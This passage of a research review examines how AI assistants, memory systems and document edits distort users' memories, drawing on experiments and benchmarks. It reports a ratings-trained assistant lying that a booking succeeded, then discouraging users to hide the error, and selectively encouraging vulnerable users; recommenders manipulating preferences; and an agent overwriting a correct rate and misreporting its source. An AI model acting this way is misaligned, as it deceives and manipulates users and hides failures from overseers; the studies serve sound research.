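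An omission could affect memory quite differently from a wrong detail. A person who saw the car hit the pedestrian may conclude that a summary without the collision is worthless and ignore what it says about the sign. If the missing event is less dramatic, the person could take its absence as weak evidence against the memory. For example, if the recap of a long call lists six decisions but not the 14 March deadline, the user may wonder whether anyone really settled the date.

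AI-written police reports raise the same problem with higher stakes. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (2026), Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, 24 hours later, an AI-generated report on it. Their *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026) reports that errors in such a report can distort both people's memory of the incident and their impression of it. The 432 participants had never seen the incident, so they were comparing two written accounts. Those who accepted the later one may have assumed that it corrected the earlier one. An officer who was there can also check the report against their own memory of the incident, but may be the person who approves it.

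### Edited photographs and generated video

People often use photographs to check what they remember, and phones now routinely edit photographs with AI. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people 24 images, including news photographs and personal pictures such as wedding photos. After an unrelated task, one group of 50 saw the same images again. A second group saw versions edited by AI, a third group saw short AI-generated videos based on the originals, and a fourth saw AI-generated videos based on the edited versions. The edits added, removed or changed people, objects or surroundings. One increased the military presence in a scene, and another removed visible effects of climate change.

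People who saw videos of edited images reported 2.05 times as many false memories of the original pictures as people who saw the originals twice, and their confidence in those false memories was 1.19 times as high. The videos therefore seem to have mainly increased the number of false memories, while making people only somewhat surer of them. When the edits involved people in the picture, false memories made up 45.3 percent of everything the video group reported remembering.

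Making a doctored film like the one in Nash and Wade's gambling experiment once took skill and a reason to deceive somebody. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe how people could now end up with misleading images by accident. A photo app might remove bystanders from a picture as clutter without keeping the original. If the picture turns out to show the scene of a crime, its owner may remember an empty street. The edited photo would seem to confirm that memory, and the owner would have no original to check it against.

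The experiment is closer to the saved word lists than to an open dispute, because nothing in an edited image signals that it conflicts with anything. Its main result is therefore about gaining false memories. An edited photograph could also lead someone to abandon a true memory if they noticed the difference. A person who clearly remembers an uncle at a wedding but cannot find him in any of the pictures might decide that he was never there.

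Some of these edits are welcome. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that AI could help people reframe painful memories, for instance by making a gloomy day in a photograph look sunny. A user who asks for this knows at the time that the sunshine is false. The edit becomes a problem if they later forget it and use the picture to check what the weather was like.

### Forgetting who wrote what

Recognising an assistant's mistake depends partly on remembering which work was the assistant's. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) asked 184 people to suggest solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean. Each person came up with five ideas for each of eight problems, then wrote a sentence about each idea. They did each step either alone or with a chatbot, so they could have an idea by themselves and write the sentence with the chatbot, or the other way round.

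About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. For each, they said whether they recognised it and whether they had produced the idea and the sentence alone or with AI. They were most accurate when they had done everything themselves. The odds of correctly naming the source of the idea were 95 percent lower when they had used AI for the idea but written the sentence alone, and 86 percent lower when they had thought of the idea alone and used AI for the sentence.

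Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so these drops don't translate directly into percentages of correct answers. Suppose, for illustration, that people were right 90 percent of the time about entirely their own work, which is odds of 9 to 1. Cutting those odds by 95 percent gives 0.45 to 1, or 31 percent correct. Cutting them by 86 percent gives 1.26 to 1, or 56 percent correct.

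When people had used AI for both steps, they did better than these two drops would predict, but still worse than when they had done both alone. Confusion was greatest when they had mixed their own work with AI's, which is how many people use assistants. Participants were appropriately less confident about work that involved AI, but they still overestimated their accuracy, by 12 percent for ideas and 6 percent for sentences.

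Participants in this experiment had done the work themselves and lost track of how they did it. Nobody gave them false information, so the result is relevant even to assistants that never make a factual mistake. Zindulka and colleagues point out that users could find an error made by AI, misremember it as their own, and think less of their expertise. Participants in the experiment by Stille and colleagues made this kind of mistake when they blamed themselves for altered answers. People can also credit the AI with ideas that were their own.

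In the deadline case, a user who finds 21 March in the calendar may mistakenly believe they typed it. They would then blame themselves for the assistant's error and count its answer twice, once from the assistant and once from the calendar. If people often misattribute work they share with AI, a user's memory of making the entry is weak protection against this double counting.

Witness statements could have the same problem. In *Tell Me What I Missed*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied how people used GPT while writing down what they remembered from a short video of a robbery. A statement written this way can mix what the witness saw with what the model suggested. If the confusion that Zindulka and colleagues found extends to memories of events, the witness may be unable to tell the two apart a week later, and rereading the statement will not help.

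### What the experiments measured

The table lists the experiments whose results bear on memory, with the source of the false information and the time before the test.

| Experiment | People | Source of the false information | Delay | Effects on memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 200 | Researchers' questions, with a chatbot told to agree | Same day and one week | More false memories; no significant difference in confidence in true ones |
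| Pataranutaporn and colleagues, articles | 180 | A chatbot or summary made to mislead | Same session | More false memories and lower confidence in true ones after the misleading chat |
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues, images | 200 | Deliberate AI edits to pictures | Same session | More false memories, held with more confidence |
| Sim and colleagues | 328 | AI summaries that researchers edited | 24 to 48 hours from video to summary, then an immediate test | Fewer correct answers about the road sign |
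| Spearing and colleagues | 432 | Errors in an AI-generated report | 24 hours from the first account to the report | Distorted memory and impressions of the incident |
| Zindulka and colleagues | 184 | None; people misremembered their own work with AI | About one week | Poorer memory of who had produced what |

None of the effects in the last column is a change in general memory distrust, but two of the experiments included questions about something close to it. Participants in *Slip Through the Chat* rated how good their memory was in general and how well they remembered visual and verbal information. In the image experiment, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested whether people's opinion of their own memory predicted who would form false memories, and found no significant relationship.

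That analysis treats trust in one's memory as a possible cause of being misled, but the same ratings could also be used as an outcome. If people who talked to the misleading chatbot rated their memory lower than those who talked to the honest one, this would be early evidence that AI can cause memory distrust. The evidence would be limited, because a single rating is noisy and people who have just taken a hard test may feel forgetful regardless of what the chatbot did. But researchers could add this comparison to the next experiment with almost no extra work, ideally with a rating before the chat as well.

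### Strangers' events and one's own life

Nearly all these participants were remembering something that had happened to other people. Hedrih notes that the material in the article experiment had no personal importance to participants and that they had only one source for it. The user with the deadline took part in the conversation and may have planned other work around the 14th, so they have more memories that could contradict a false date.

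An assistant could also mislead a user more easily about personal events. There is security footage of the robbery, but often no independent record of a private conversation. An assistant that has stored many details of a user's life could easily include some of them in a false account. Chan and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of eight experiments in which researchers suggested false events to 423 people. About 30 percent formed false memories. The figure rose to 46 percent when researchers included information about the person, asked them to imagine the event and didn't show them a photograph. The analysis combined these three conditions, so it doesn't show how much the personal information contributed.

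### Planned deception and ordinary mistakes

Researchers who study false memories have good reason to write the false information themselves. They can choose a plausible detail that some people will half remember and that has a clear right answer, such as a stop sign in place of a yield sign. AI systems do not select their errors this way. Many of their mistakes will concern things the user remembers perfectly, and others will be too trivial to matter or too absurd to believe.

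Experiments in which researchers choose the errors may therefore overstate the harm of an average mistake. They are a better guide to deliberate misuse, because someone who wants to mislead a user would also pick a plausible detail. To study ordinary mistakes, researchers could show people a video and then give them unedited AI summaries of it. Sim and colleagues already have 20 such summaries, 19 of which omit the crash.

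False information was also unusually common in the experiments. In the robbery experiment, five of the 25 questions were misleading. Over months, a user would probably stop trusting an assistant that was wrong so often, at least when events revealed the mistakes. A more accurate assistant makes fewer errors but gives people a better reason to believe each one, as the intact word lists did in the experiments by Risko and colleagues.

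### One session and months of use

The longest delay in these experiments was about a week, and no participant kept using the same assistant during that time. The erosion model suggests why months of use could matter even if each effect is small. If a user's memory is right 90 percent of the time and an assistant is right 98 percent of the time, with two possible answers to each question and independent errors, they will disagree an average of 11.6 times in 100 consultations. The user will be wrong in 9.8 of those disagreements and the assistant in 1.8.

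If the user consults the assistant five times a week about something they remember, they will have ten disagreements with it in about four months. In the erosion model, that is enough to lower a user's trust in their own memory from 0.9 to 0.6 if they accept the blame every time. The assistant would have been wrong in only one or two of the ten disagreements, so most of the loss would come from those in which it was right.

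Researchers would miss this process if they looked only for the assistant's mistakes. They would need to record how often the assistant confirmed people's memories and how often it disputed them, and compare people's trust in their memory with its accuracy. They would also need a group that used an ordinary calendar for the same months, since any good record will sometimes show that its owner misremembered.

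## Tests of errors in assistants' memories and document edits

The last calculation assumed an assistant that is right 98 percent of the time and is therefore rarely at fault when it disagrees with the user. Several memory systems have scored far lower on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems, though the questions are probably harder than everyday ones. Other benchmarks measure how much AI models damage documents while editing them.

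### Which step goes wrong

Chen and colleagues built HaluMem to score extraction, updating and answering separately, because a failure at any step can produce the same wrong date. They generated 20 imaginary users whose jobs, health and tastes change over ten to twenty years, along with about 30,000 rounds of conversation with an assistant. They planned each life in advance, so they knew which 14,948 facts a memory system should save and which of those later changed. They checked the saved entries after each session and asked 3,467 questions along the way. GPT-4o answered the questions using the entries each system retrieved, and it also graded the results.

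HaluMem tested six products that developers can add to an assistant. It did not test the built-in memories of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The table gives percentages for five of the six products. It omits a second version of Mem0, which scored within two percentage points of the first on all these measures.

| Memory system | Facts saved | Changes recorded correctly | Changes missed | Questions answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Left unanswered |
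|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1 | 62.1 | 37.5 | 67.2 | 15.2 | 17.6 |
| Zep | Not measured | 47.3 | 52.3 | 55.5 | 21.9 | 22.6 |
| Supermemory | 41.5 | 16.4 | 82.5 | 54.1 | 22.2 | 23.7 |
| Mem0 | 42.9 | 25.5 | 74.0 | 53.0 | 19.2 | 27.8 |
| Memobase | 14.6 | 5.2 | 94.3 | 35.3 | 30.0 | 34.7 |

Even the best system failed to answer a third of the questions correctly. The systems did better on facts that the researchers had marked as important. Mem0's score for saving facts rises from 43 to 65 percent when important facts count for more, so it may be more likely to save a client's deadline than a passing remark.

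MemOS ranked first, but several of the researchers work for MemTensor, the company that develops it, which is a reason to be careful with the ranking. The researchers did release their data and code, and they also published an unfavorable result for MemOS on the error in the example of Linda and Joseph.

### How early errors carry forward

In that example, the system saved "Mark", a name that only the assistant had used, although the user had just said "Joseph". HaluMem tests for a similar failure by having the assistant mention false details that the imaginary user neither confirms nor corrects. A good memory system would ignore them. MemOS saved 55 percent of these details, more than any other system. In a second version of the test, the researchers added irrelevant conversation until each user's history was several times as long, and MemOS then saved 71 percent. Memobase saved only 19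 percent of the false details in the shorter version, but it saved little information of any kind.

These systems therefore often treat a user's silence as agreement. Suppose an assistant mentions "your deadline on the 21st" while helping with something else, and the user doesn't correct it. The memory system may then store that date, and the assistant can later retrieve it as if it came from the user. This is the double-counting mistake described earlier, except that the software makes it before the user has compared anything.

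Memory systems can also carry errors forward by missing changes. In another of HaluMem's examples, the assistant recalls that a user's health has improved to "Good", the user answers that it has since worsened to "Poor", and the system still records "Good". All the systems missed far more changes than they recorded wrongly, and the rate of wrong updates never exceeded 2 percent. Chen and colleagues attribute most missed changes to failures at the extraction step, since a system that never saved the first fact has nothing to update. The assistant may then have no answer. But if the system did save the first fact, missing the change leaves the old version in place, and the assistant can state it with confidence. HaluMem counts both cases as omissions, although only the second is likely to produce a contradiction, so the low rate of wrong updates does not show that such contradictions are rare.

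Models handle outdated memory entries poorly when no newer entry corrects them. In *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026), strong models that received both an outdated note and its correction usually avoided the outdated one. Without the correction, every model tested followed the old note between 69 and 97 percent of the time. *Governance-State Corruption in Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) compared several ways of corrupting memory entries and found that outdated entries lowered scores the most for models from all six providers tested, by 32 to 58 points. Across all the kinds of corruption in that test, scores fell by about 28 points on average. Outsiders can also plant false entries deliberately.

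Early failures do not always lead to a wrong answer. With the longer histories, the share of facts that Mem0 saved fell from 43 to 3 percent. Its correct answers fell from 53 to 28 percent, but nearly all of the difference came from questions it left unanswered, and the share of wrong answers dropped slightly. A memory system that saves almost nothing mostly fails to help, but it has less material with which to contradict the user than one that saves a great deal, including its own assistant's mistakes.

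### Losing track of who said what

To settle a dispute about a date, the user needs to know where the assistant's version came from. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (Ding and Wu, 2026) tests whether memory systems keep that information. Its test, MEMPROBE, adapts experiments on human memory, including Loftus's work on the misinformation effect.

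Each of its 56 short histories establishes a fact and then introduces a challenge to it. The challenge may be credible, such as a correction by the user, or unreliable, such as a rumour or a statement the assistant invented. The researchers then ask for the current fact, the previous one, the source of the information and the order of events. Fourteen histories deal with misinformation, and the rest deal with confusion between similar facts, challenges to facts repeated many times in the conversation, and challenges made just after someone has mentioned the old fact.

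The next table gives the percentage of correct answers. In the first row, the model that wrote the answers had the entire history instead of a memory system's entries.

| System | Misinformation histories | Questions about sources and conflicts, all histories |
|---|---|---|
| Entire history | 91.1 | 66.1 |
| A-MEM | 85.7 | 64.5 |
| Cognee | 80.4 | 64.5 |
| LangMem | 66.1 | 46.8 |
| Graphiti | 60.7 | 41.9 |
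| MemoryOS (unrelated to MemOS) | 55.4 | 33.9 |
| Mem0 | 46.4 | 17.7 |

All six systems did worse on sources than on misinformation overall. Some of the difficulty lies in the source questions themselves, since even a model with the entire history got a third of them wrong. Ding and Wu read every source error to find out what caused the rest. For Mem0, the source was missing from the retrieved entries in 20 of 27 cases, so no model could have recovered it from them. For A-MEM, this was true in only 2 of 8 cases. The students in Risko and colleagues' experiments had a similar problem when they recognised a word but forgot where they had come across it. With a memory system like Mem0, a user who asks "When did I tell you that?" may be asking for information that the system discarded when it wrote the entry.

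Two systems with nearly the same overall score could also mislead the user in opposite ways. LangMem gave the current fact correctly 80 percent of the time and the previous one 68 percent, while Graphiti gave the current fact correctly 66 percent of the time and the previous one 96 percent. Suppose the client first proposed 21 March and then settled on the 14th. An assistant using Graphiti would be more likely to insist on the 21st. An assistant using LangMem would be more likely to have the right date but also more likely to have lost the earlier proposal, so it might tell a user who correctly remembers discussing the 21st that nobody ever mentioned it.

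MEMPROBE is small, with only 56 questions about misinformation, so a single answer moves a score by almost two points and small gaps in the table mean little. The scores also depend on the model that reads the entries. When Ding and Wu replaced that model with a weaker one, A-MEM's overall score fell from 88 to 73 percent, but the ranking of the six systems hardly changed.

### Measuring the damage to a document

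Errors in an assistant's memory do not change the user's other records. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) introduced a test, DELEGATE-52, to measure how AI editing affects documents themselves. In the test, 19 models edited real documents from 52 professional domains, including accounting ledgers, recipes, subtitles and sheet music.

Checking thousands of edited documents by hand would be very expensive, so the researchers used pairs of edits in which the second should undo the first. In one pair, the model splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one ledger in date order. A model that makes no mistakes returns the original. Each edit takes place in a new session, and Laban told VentureBeat in *Frontier AI models don't just delete document content* that the models "do not know whether a task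 is a forward or backward step".

If s is the original document and ŝ is the version after k edits, or k/2 round trips, the score is

RS@k = sim(s, ŝ)

The function sim compares the content of the two versions and equals 1 when nothing has been lost or altered. Laban and colleagues wrote a separate comparison for each domain. For recipes, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score a lot, but rewriting 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms does not lower it. The method cannot test edits that cannot be reversed, and it could miss an error that the second edit happens to cancel.

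In the main experiment, each document went through ten round trips, or 20 edits. The documents were at most a few thousand words long, and the models also received related files they did not need. Scores in the table are percentages. A critical failure is a single round trip that lowers the score by at least ten points.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a critical failure within 20 edits |
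|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55% |
| GPT 4.1 | 88.9 | 49.5 | 80% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 96% |

The first three models performed best in the test, corrupting an average of about 25 percent of a document's content by the end. The average across all 19 models was 50 percent.

Critical failures accounted for about 80 percent of the damage, although the 25 percent average might suggest a steady loss of 1 or 2 percent per edit. Many other round trips left the document almost perfect. A user who carefully checks the first few edits may therefore find nothing wrong, stop checking and miss the one that ruins the file. Students in the experiments by Risko and colleagues had the same kind of reason to trust the fourth list, because the first three were intact.

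Weaker models mostly deleted content, which a user might notice from a missing section, while the best models mostly altered it without removing it. A ledger with the right number of entries but some wrong amounts looks complete, so a user who did not memorise the amounts has little reason to check it again.

The risk to an ordinary user depends heavily on the task. Of the 19 models, 17 did essentially no damage to Python code. Edits that reorganise a whole document, such as splitting and merging, did more damage than local changes, so moving one calendar appointment should be much safer than these figures imply. A long contract is at greater risk. GPT 5.4 scored 91 percent after 20 edits on documents of about 750 words, but 60 percent on documents ten times as long. Giving the models basic tools for reading and writing files and running code did not help, and GPT 5.4's score fell from 71.5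 to 68.3 percent.

Laban and his co-authors work at Microsoft, which published a clarification after their paper drew wide attention. *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test that does not measure what happens to users, and says commercial products can reduce the damage with extra checks and specialised tools. This is plausible, since the file tools in the experiment were deliberately simple. But Microsoft sells such products and gives no figures for how much the extra checks help.

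Even a correct edit can leave a document that contradicts itself. *EditPropBench* (2026) tests whether a model that changes one fact in a scientific manuscript also updates the other passages that depend on it. The best editor missed about 30 percent of the harder passages, which refer to the fact only indirectly. If an assistant changes a deadline in the first clause of a contract but leaves "two weeks after signing" in the ninth, parties who later remember different deadlines can each find a clause that supports their memory.

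### Newer models

The DELEGATE-52 scores only cover models up to early 2026, and Microsoft's clarification adds no scores for later models. Scores for OpenAI's models rose from 14.7 percent for the November 2024 version of GPT 4o to 71.5 percent for the March 2026 version of GPT 5.4. The strongest models of late 2026 therefore probably do less damage, but how much less is unknown.

A related test, *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), did include newer models. It examines what AI agents do when a user falsely claims that correct work contains an error. In one task, a finance employee pasted a line of text saying that the approved dollar-to-euro rate had moved from 0.92 to 0.88. GPT-5.6 Sol had the correct rate in the file changed to 0.88 and told the user that it now matched the "live Treasury snapshot". The paper classes 35 percent of this model's runs as destructive corrections. Grok 4.5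 also accepted the claim, but its run ended before it changed the file.

Here the user is wrong, and the assistant damages an accurate record by giving in. If the user with the deadline misremembered it as the 21st and complained about a calendar that correctly showed the 14th, an assistant like this might change the entry to the 21st. The calendar would then confirm the false memory, and the user would have lost the record most likely to correct it.

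### Errors that users see and errors they don't

Some of these failures reach the user immediately. In *MemUse*, Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara (2026) ran an AI diary companion called Luke for four months with 40 paid participants. When one participant asked whether Luke remembered their earlier talk about Brittany, it replied, "We haven't talked about Brittany yet in our chats", although they had. To the user, the gap in Luke's memory looked like a denial, much like the false claim in the experiment by Mazzoni and colleagues, where a researcher told people they had never performed an action. The reply "I can't find that" would have told the user about the gap without disputing that the conversation took place.

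When an error is visible, the user can object while their own memory is fresh. Nothing alerts the user to errors like the false entries in HaluMem and the altered amounts in DELEGATE-52, which may surface only when a question or a deadline brings them up. By then, the user may not remember the original well enough to catch the error. In the experiments by Sagana and colleagues, people caught far fewer changes after a month. There may also be nothing left to show that the error came from the assistant, so it looks like an ordinary record.

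Developers may not learn much about either kind of error from user ratings. Sumida and colleagues randomly varied how much of the past conversations Luke could access in each session. The versions' accuracy on existing memory tests ranged from 20 to 70 percent, yet average user satisfaction barely differed between them. This suggests that a large improvement in factual recall can leave satisfaction almost unchanged. It doesn't show that users are indifferent to memory in general, because every version had at least a summary of earlier conversations.

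### From test scores to real disputes

Suppose a user's memory is right with probability m, and an assistant gives a right answer with probability c and a wrong one with probability w. If their errors are independent, the assistant wrongly contradicts the user with probability mw and rightly corrects the user with probability (1 − m)c. Leaving aside cases where both are wrong, the share of disagreements in which the assistant is at fault is

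mw / [mw + (1 − m)c]

If a user's memory is right 90 percent of the time (m = 0.9) and the assistant is right 98 percent of the time and wrong the other 2 percent, the chance that the assistant is the one in error when only one of them is right is 16 percent. The chance rises to 67 percent with MemOS's results in HaluMem, where c is 0.672 and w is 0.152, and to 88 percent with Memobase's. For this user, the error is more likely to be the assistant's when the assistant gives more than one wrong answer for every nine right ones, and all the systems in HaluMem were well above that ratio.

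Those percentages do not describe real users. Chen and colleagues wrote their conversations to contain many changes and false details, and people may ask their assistants mostly about simpler things. The user's and the assistant's errors are also unlikely to be independent, because a deadline that moved twice can confuse both. And a person who is sure of a date may never ask about it, and so would not notice the conflict with the assistant's wrong entry until it appeared in a reminder.

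References to the past are also much rarer in real conversations than in benchmarks. Sumida and colleagues found 147 moments in which a user or Luke explicitly drew on an earlier conversation, about one for every 73 user messages. They then gave the model behind Luke, GPT-4.1-mini, the full history and had it answer again at 72 moments where the user had raised the past. It invented details in 17 of the 72 replies. If Luke had made those errors in the actual conversations, that would have been about one per 635 user messages, or fewer than one for every two participants over four months. When Luke had brought up the past unprompted, it had invented only 3 of 70 references.

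This figure is the closest available to a rate from real use, but it is rough. An invented detail does not always contradict the user, and the researchers could detect only explicit references to the past. GPT-4.1-mini is also an old, small model. Luke was a diary companion without access to anyone's calendar or files, so the study could not capture the errors that would matter most to the user with the deadline.

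User complaints cannot show how often these errors happen. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) categorizes failures that people reported on Reddit after giving tasks to AI agents, which helps show what kinds of failure occur. But nobody knows how many tasks went well for each one that led to a post. People also report only the errors they notice, so a user who wrongly accepts the assistant's date would not report it.

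To calculate a usable rate, researchers would need a random sample of conversations, from users who agreed to take part, in which the assistant stated something about the user's past. For each statement, they would need to know what the user believed beforehand and what an independent source, such as a client's email, establishes. They would have to count the cases where the assistant agreed with the user as well as those where it disagreed. For documents, they could compare the versions before and after each edit with what the user had asked for, and count the changes that nobody requested. AI companies already hold many of the conversations and some of the edit histories, but not the users' prior beliefs, so researchers would have to ask users about those before the assistant replied.

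## Evidence that systems optimized on user behaviour change their users

Those tests did not reward systems for misleading anyone. But developers tune many products towards what users do, such as clicking on a post, rating an answer or coming back the next day. A system tuned this way can raise its score by serving users better, or by changing users so that they are easier to serve. Researchers analysed the second possibility in recommender systems, the software that chooses posts and videos for a feed, before assistants like ChatGPT were widely used.

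### Why changing a user can pay

Suppose a feed shows a user one video today and one tomorrow, and scores a point for each click. The user clicks on cooking videos 50 percent of the time and on celebrity gossip 40 percent of the time. Seeing gossip today would make the user like it more and raise the chance of a click on gossip tomorrow to 70 percent. Cooking videos have no such effect. The feed has four possible plans.

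| Today, then tomorrow | Expected clicks today | Expected clicks tomorrow | Total | Total by the user's original tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking, cooking | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Cooking, gossip | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Gossip, cooking | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Gossip, gossip | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Showing gossip twice scores highest, although the user initially preferred cooking. It loses 0.1 clicks today but gains 0.2 tomorrow. Judged by the user's original tastes, it is the worst of the four plans.

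If a click tomorrow counts γ times as much as a click today, showing gossip on both days scores higher than showing cooking on both days when 0.4 + 0.7γ > 0.5 + 0.5γ, that is, when γ > 0.5. A system that counts only the current click shows cooking on both days.

Some changes of taste are welcome. A music service that plays jazz to someone who doesn't yet like it uses the same calculation, and the listener may be grateful. But the score is the same whether or not the user would approve of the change.

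### Simulations from 2020 to 2022

Making a system short-sighted does not always stop it from acting to increase later rewards. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) gave learning programs a game in which one move earns half a point more now and the other earns a full point more in the next round. A program that learns only from its current reward should take the half point, and with ordinary training the programs almost always did. The researchers then ran many copies of a program at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often gave up the half point to earn more in the next round.

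The same selection step had a similar effect in a toy news recommender. Its predictions became accurate sooner, and the simulated readers' interests changed faster and further. Krueger and colleagues also tried rotating the copies among different environments, so that no copy could benefit from its own earlier actions. This worked in the simple game but not in the news recommender.

Companies also compare versions of a product and keep the one that does best. A developer could train an assistant only to please users in each reply, then keep whichever version has the most active users after a month. This selection could favour a version that has made its users less willing to rely on themselves, even though nobody trained it to do so.

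*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) introduced the term "user tampering" for when a recommender learns to change people's opinions because this raises their later engagement. Reinforcement learning is training that adjusts a system's behaviour towards whatever earns more reward over time. In the paper's simulation, a recommender made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Whenever users saw an article from the opposing side, they became more attached to their own.

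The recommender learned to identify which side a user was on, then show articles from the other side, which the user rarely clicked. For most of the second half of the session, it showed articles from the user's own side, which the user now clicked more often. It did the same with users it had not been trained on, but mostly showed centrists what they already liked. A crude alternative that recommended at random for a while and then stuck with the most popular source earned similar rewards. The recommender therefore learned to tamper with users even though it gained little reward by doing so.

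Kasirzadeh and Evans also define a system as exploiting tampering if it ever makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations could not affect users' later tastes. This definition compares two trained systems and does not require guessing what either one intends.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tried to measure and limit how recommender systems shift users' preferences in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They scored simulated users' choices against three sets of tastes: those the users had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The third set is a rough stand-in for how people would change without a recommender.

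| Recommender | Score by current tastes | Score by initial tastes | Score by tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, penalized for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by showing content that the same users would have found worthless at the start. The short-term recommender also changed users' tastes, though less. The penalty largely fixed the problem but reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by 30 percent. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a company that sells advertising might consider it large.

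In all three simulations, the researchers wrote the rules by which users changed. Krueger and colleagues stress that they designed their simulated readers' interests to shift, and Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded. The simulations show that a learning system can find and use a way to change people if one exists, but not how easily real people change. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation of preferences happens in practice.

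### Language models trained on approval

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give assistants a more direct signal than clicks. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on such ratings from users simulated by other language models. They started with a safety-trained model, let it talk to the simulated users, trained it on both the well-rated and badly rated conversations, and repeated the process.

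In one task, a user asked for a booking, and the booking tool returned an error that only the assistant could see. Users tended to give low ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. The assistant learned to say that the booking had gone through, and also to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The researchers then removed conversations from the training data that another model had flagged as harmful. The assistant stopped lying but learned to discourage users from booking instead.

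This discouragement is the closest any of these systems came to causing doubt. The assistant could hide its failure by making users less sure of their plans. The users doubted a decision rather than a memory, but an assistant would be in much the same position if a user found a wrong date in their calendar, since it could hide the error by making the user less sure of the date they remembered.

In another task, simulated users who wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, asked the assistant for support. Most rewarded good advice, and only 2 percent rewarded encouragement. The model learned to recognise that 2 percent from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while continuing to advise everyone else properly. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original, so a developer who checked only average behaviour would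 have missed the harm.

The conversations lasted only one or two turns, so this behaviour did not require planning ahead. In the gossip example, the feed's gain comes only after an initial loss, whereas a false "your ticket is booked" earns approval immediately. Training for longer conversations of up to ten steps was too unstable to produce more harm. Williams and colleagues attribute this to the weakness of their training method.

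Simulated users may reward things that few real people would, but the 2 percent result weakens this objection because a small minority of users was enough to produce the effect. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and others in which training on human ratings led models to mislead the raters about factual and programming questions.

Developers have since reported similar pressures in deployed products. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots in production, describes models that predict whether a user will give a thumbs up or continue the conversation. The developers decided against training chatbots directly on these predictions. Users often gave a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so the prediction favoured flattery. They also tended to leave early clarifying questions unrated and give the final answer a thumbs up, so the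 prediction favoured long replies over questions. The developers kept the predictions only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies.

The bias against asking questions matters when an assistant has two dates on record for a project deadline. It should ask which date the client confirmed, but a system trained on thumbs-up ratings would learn to state one confidently instead.

*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a 2025 system by Han and colleagues that learned from users' positive reactions in live traffic. The system improved in live use, but training also created pressure to game the measure. The 2026 paper proposes predicting several kinds of behaviour over several periods, so that developers can see which one a system is exploiting. If ratings rose but return visits fell a month later, that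 would look suspicious, but a rise in both could still come from users who had become dependent.

### How memory makes assistants more agreeable

Sycophancy usually means agreeing with what a user has just said. An assistant with memory can also agree with something the user said weeks ago and has not mentioned since. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, measured this with generated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief. They then asked a model a related question, giving it either the whole conversation or the notes a memory system made from it. The table shows the percentage of cases in which GPT-5.2 switched to the user's wrong answer, among questions it answered correctly with no history.

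| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral judgments |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7 | 18.1 |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6 | 34.3 |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5 | 41.2 |

The notes did far more harm than the conversation they came from. Bensal and colleagues, who work at the AI company Writer, mainly blame extraction, which keeps the user's claim and drops the discussion around it. With Mem0, the rate was 43.7 percent when the assistant in the conversation had supported a moral claim, and barely lower, at 42.1 percent, when it had objected. The rate fell to 6.9 percent when the user had also accepted the objection.

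The small effect on science questions offers little reassurance about personal memories. A model can check a user's mistake about chemistry against its own knowledge, but its only information about the user's deadline comes from the notes and connected records. Relying on stored information can also help a user who is right. When the stored belief was correct and the model had been wrong without it, the memory systems corrected 72 to 87 percent of moral answers and 38 to 43 percent of scientific ones.

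One proposed remedy is to let the memory system read the assistant's messages as well as the user's. In Bensal and colleagues' tests, this reduced sycophancy without making the system worse at recalling facts. But HaluMem showed that memory systems already save many of the assistant's errors. A system that gives more weight to the assistant's messages could preserve more of the assistant's corrections and more of its mistakes, unless each note records who said what.

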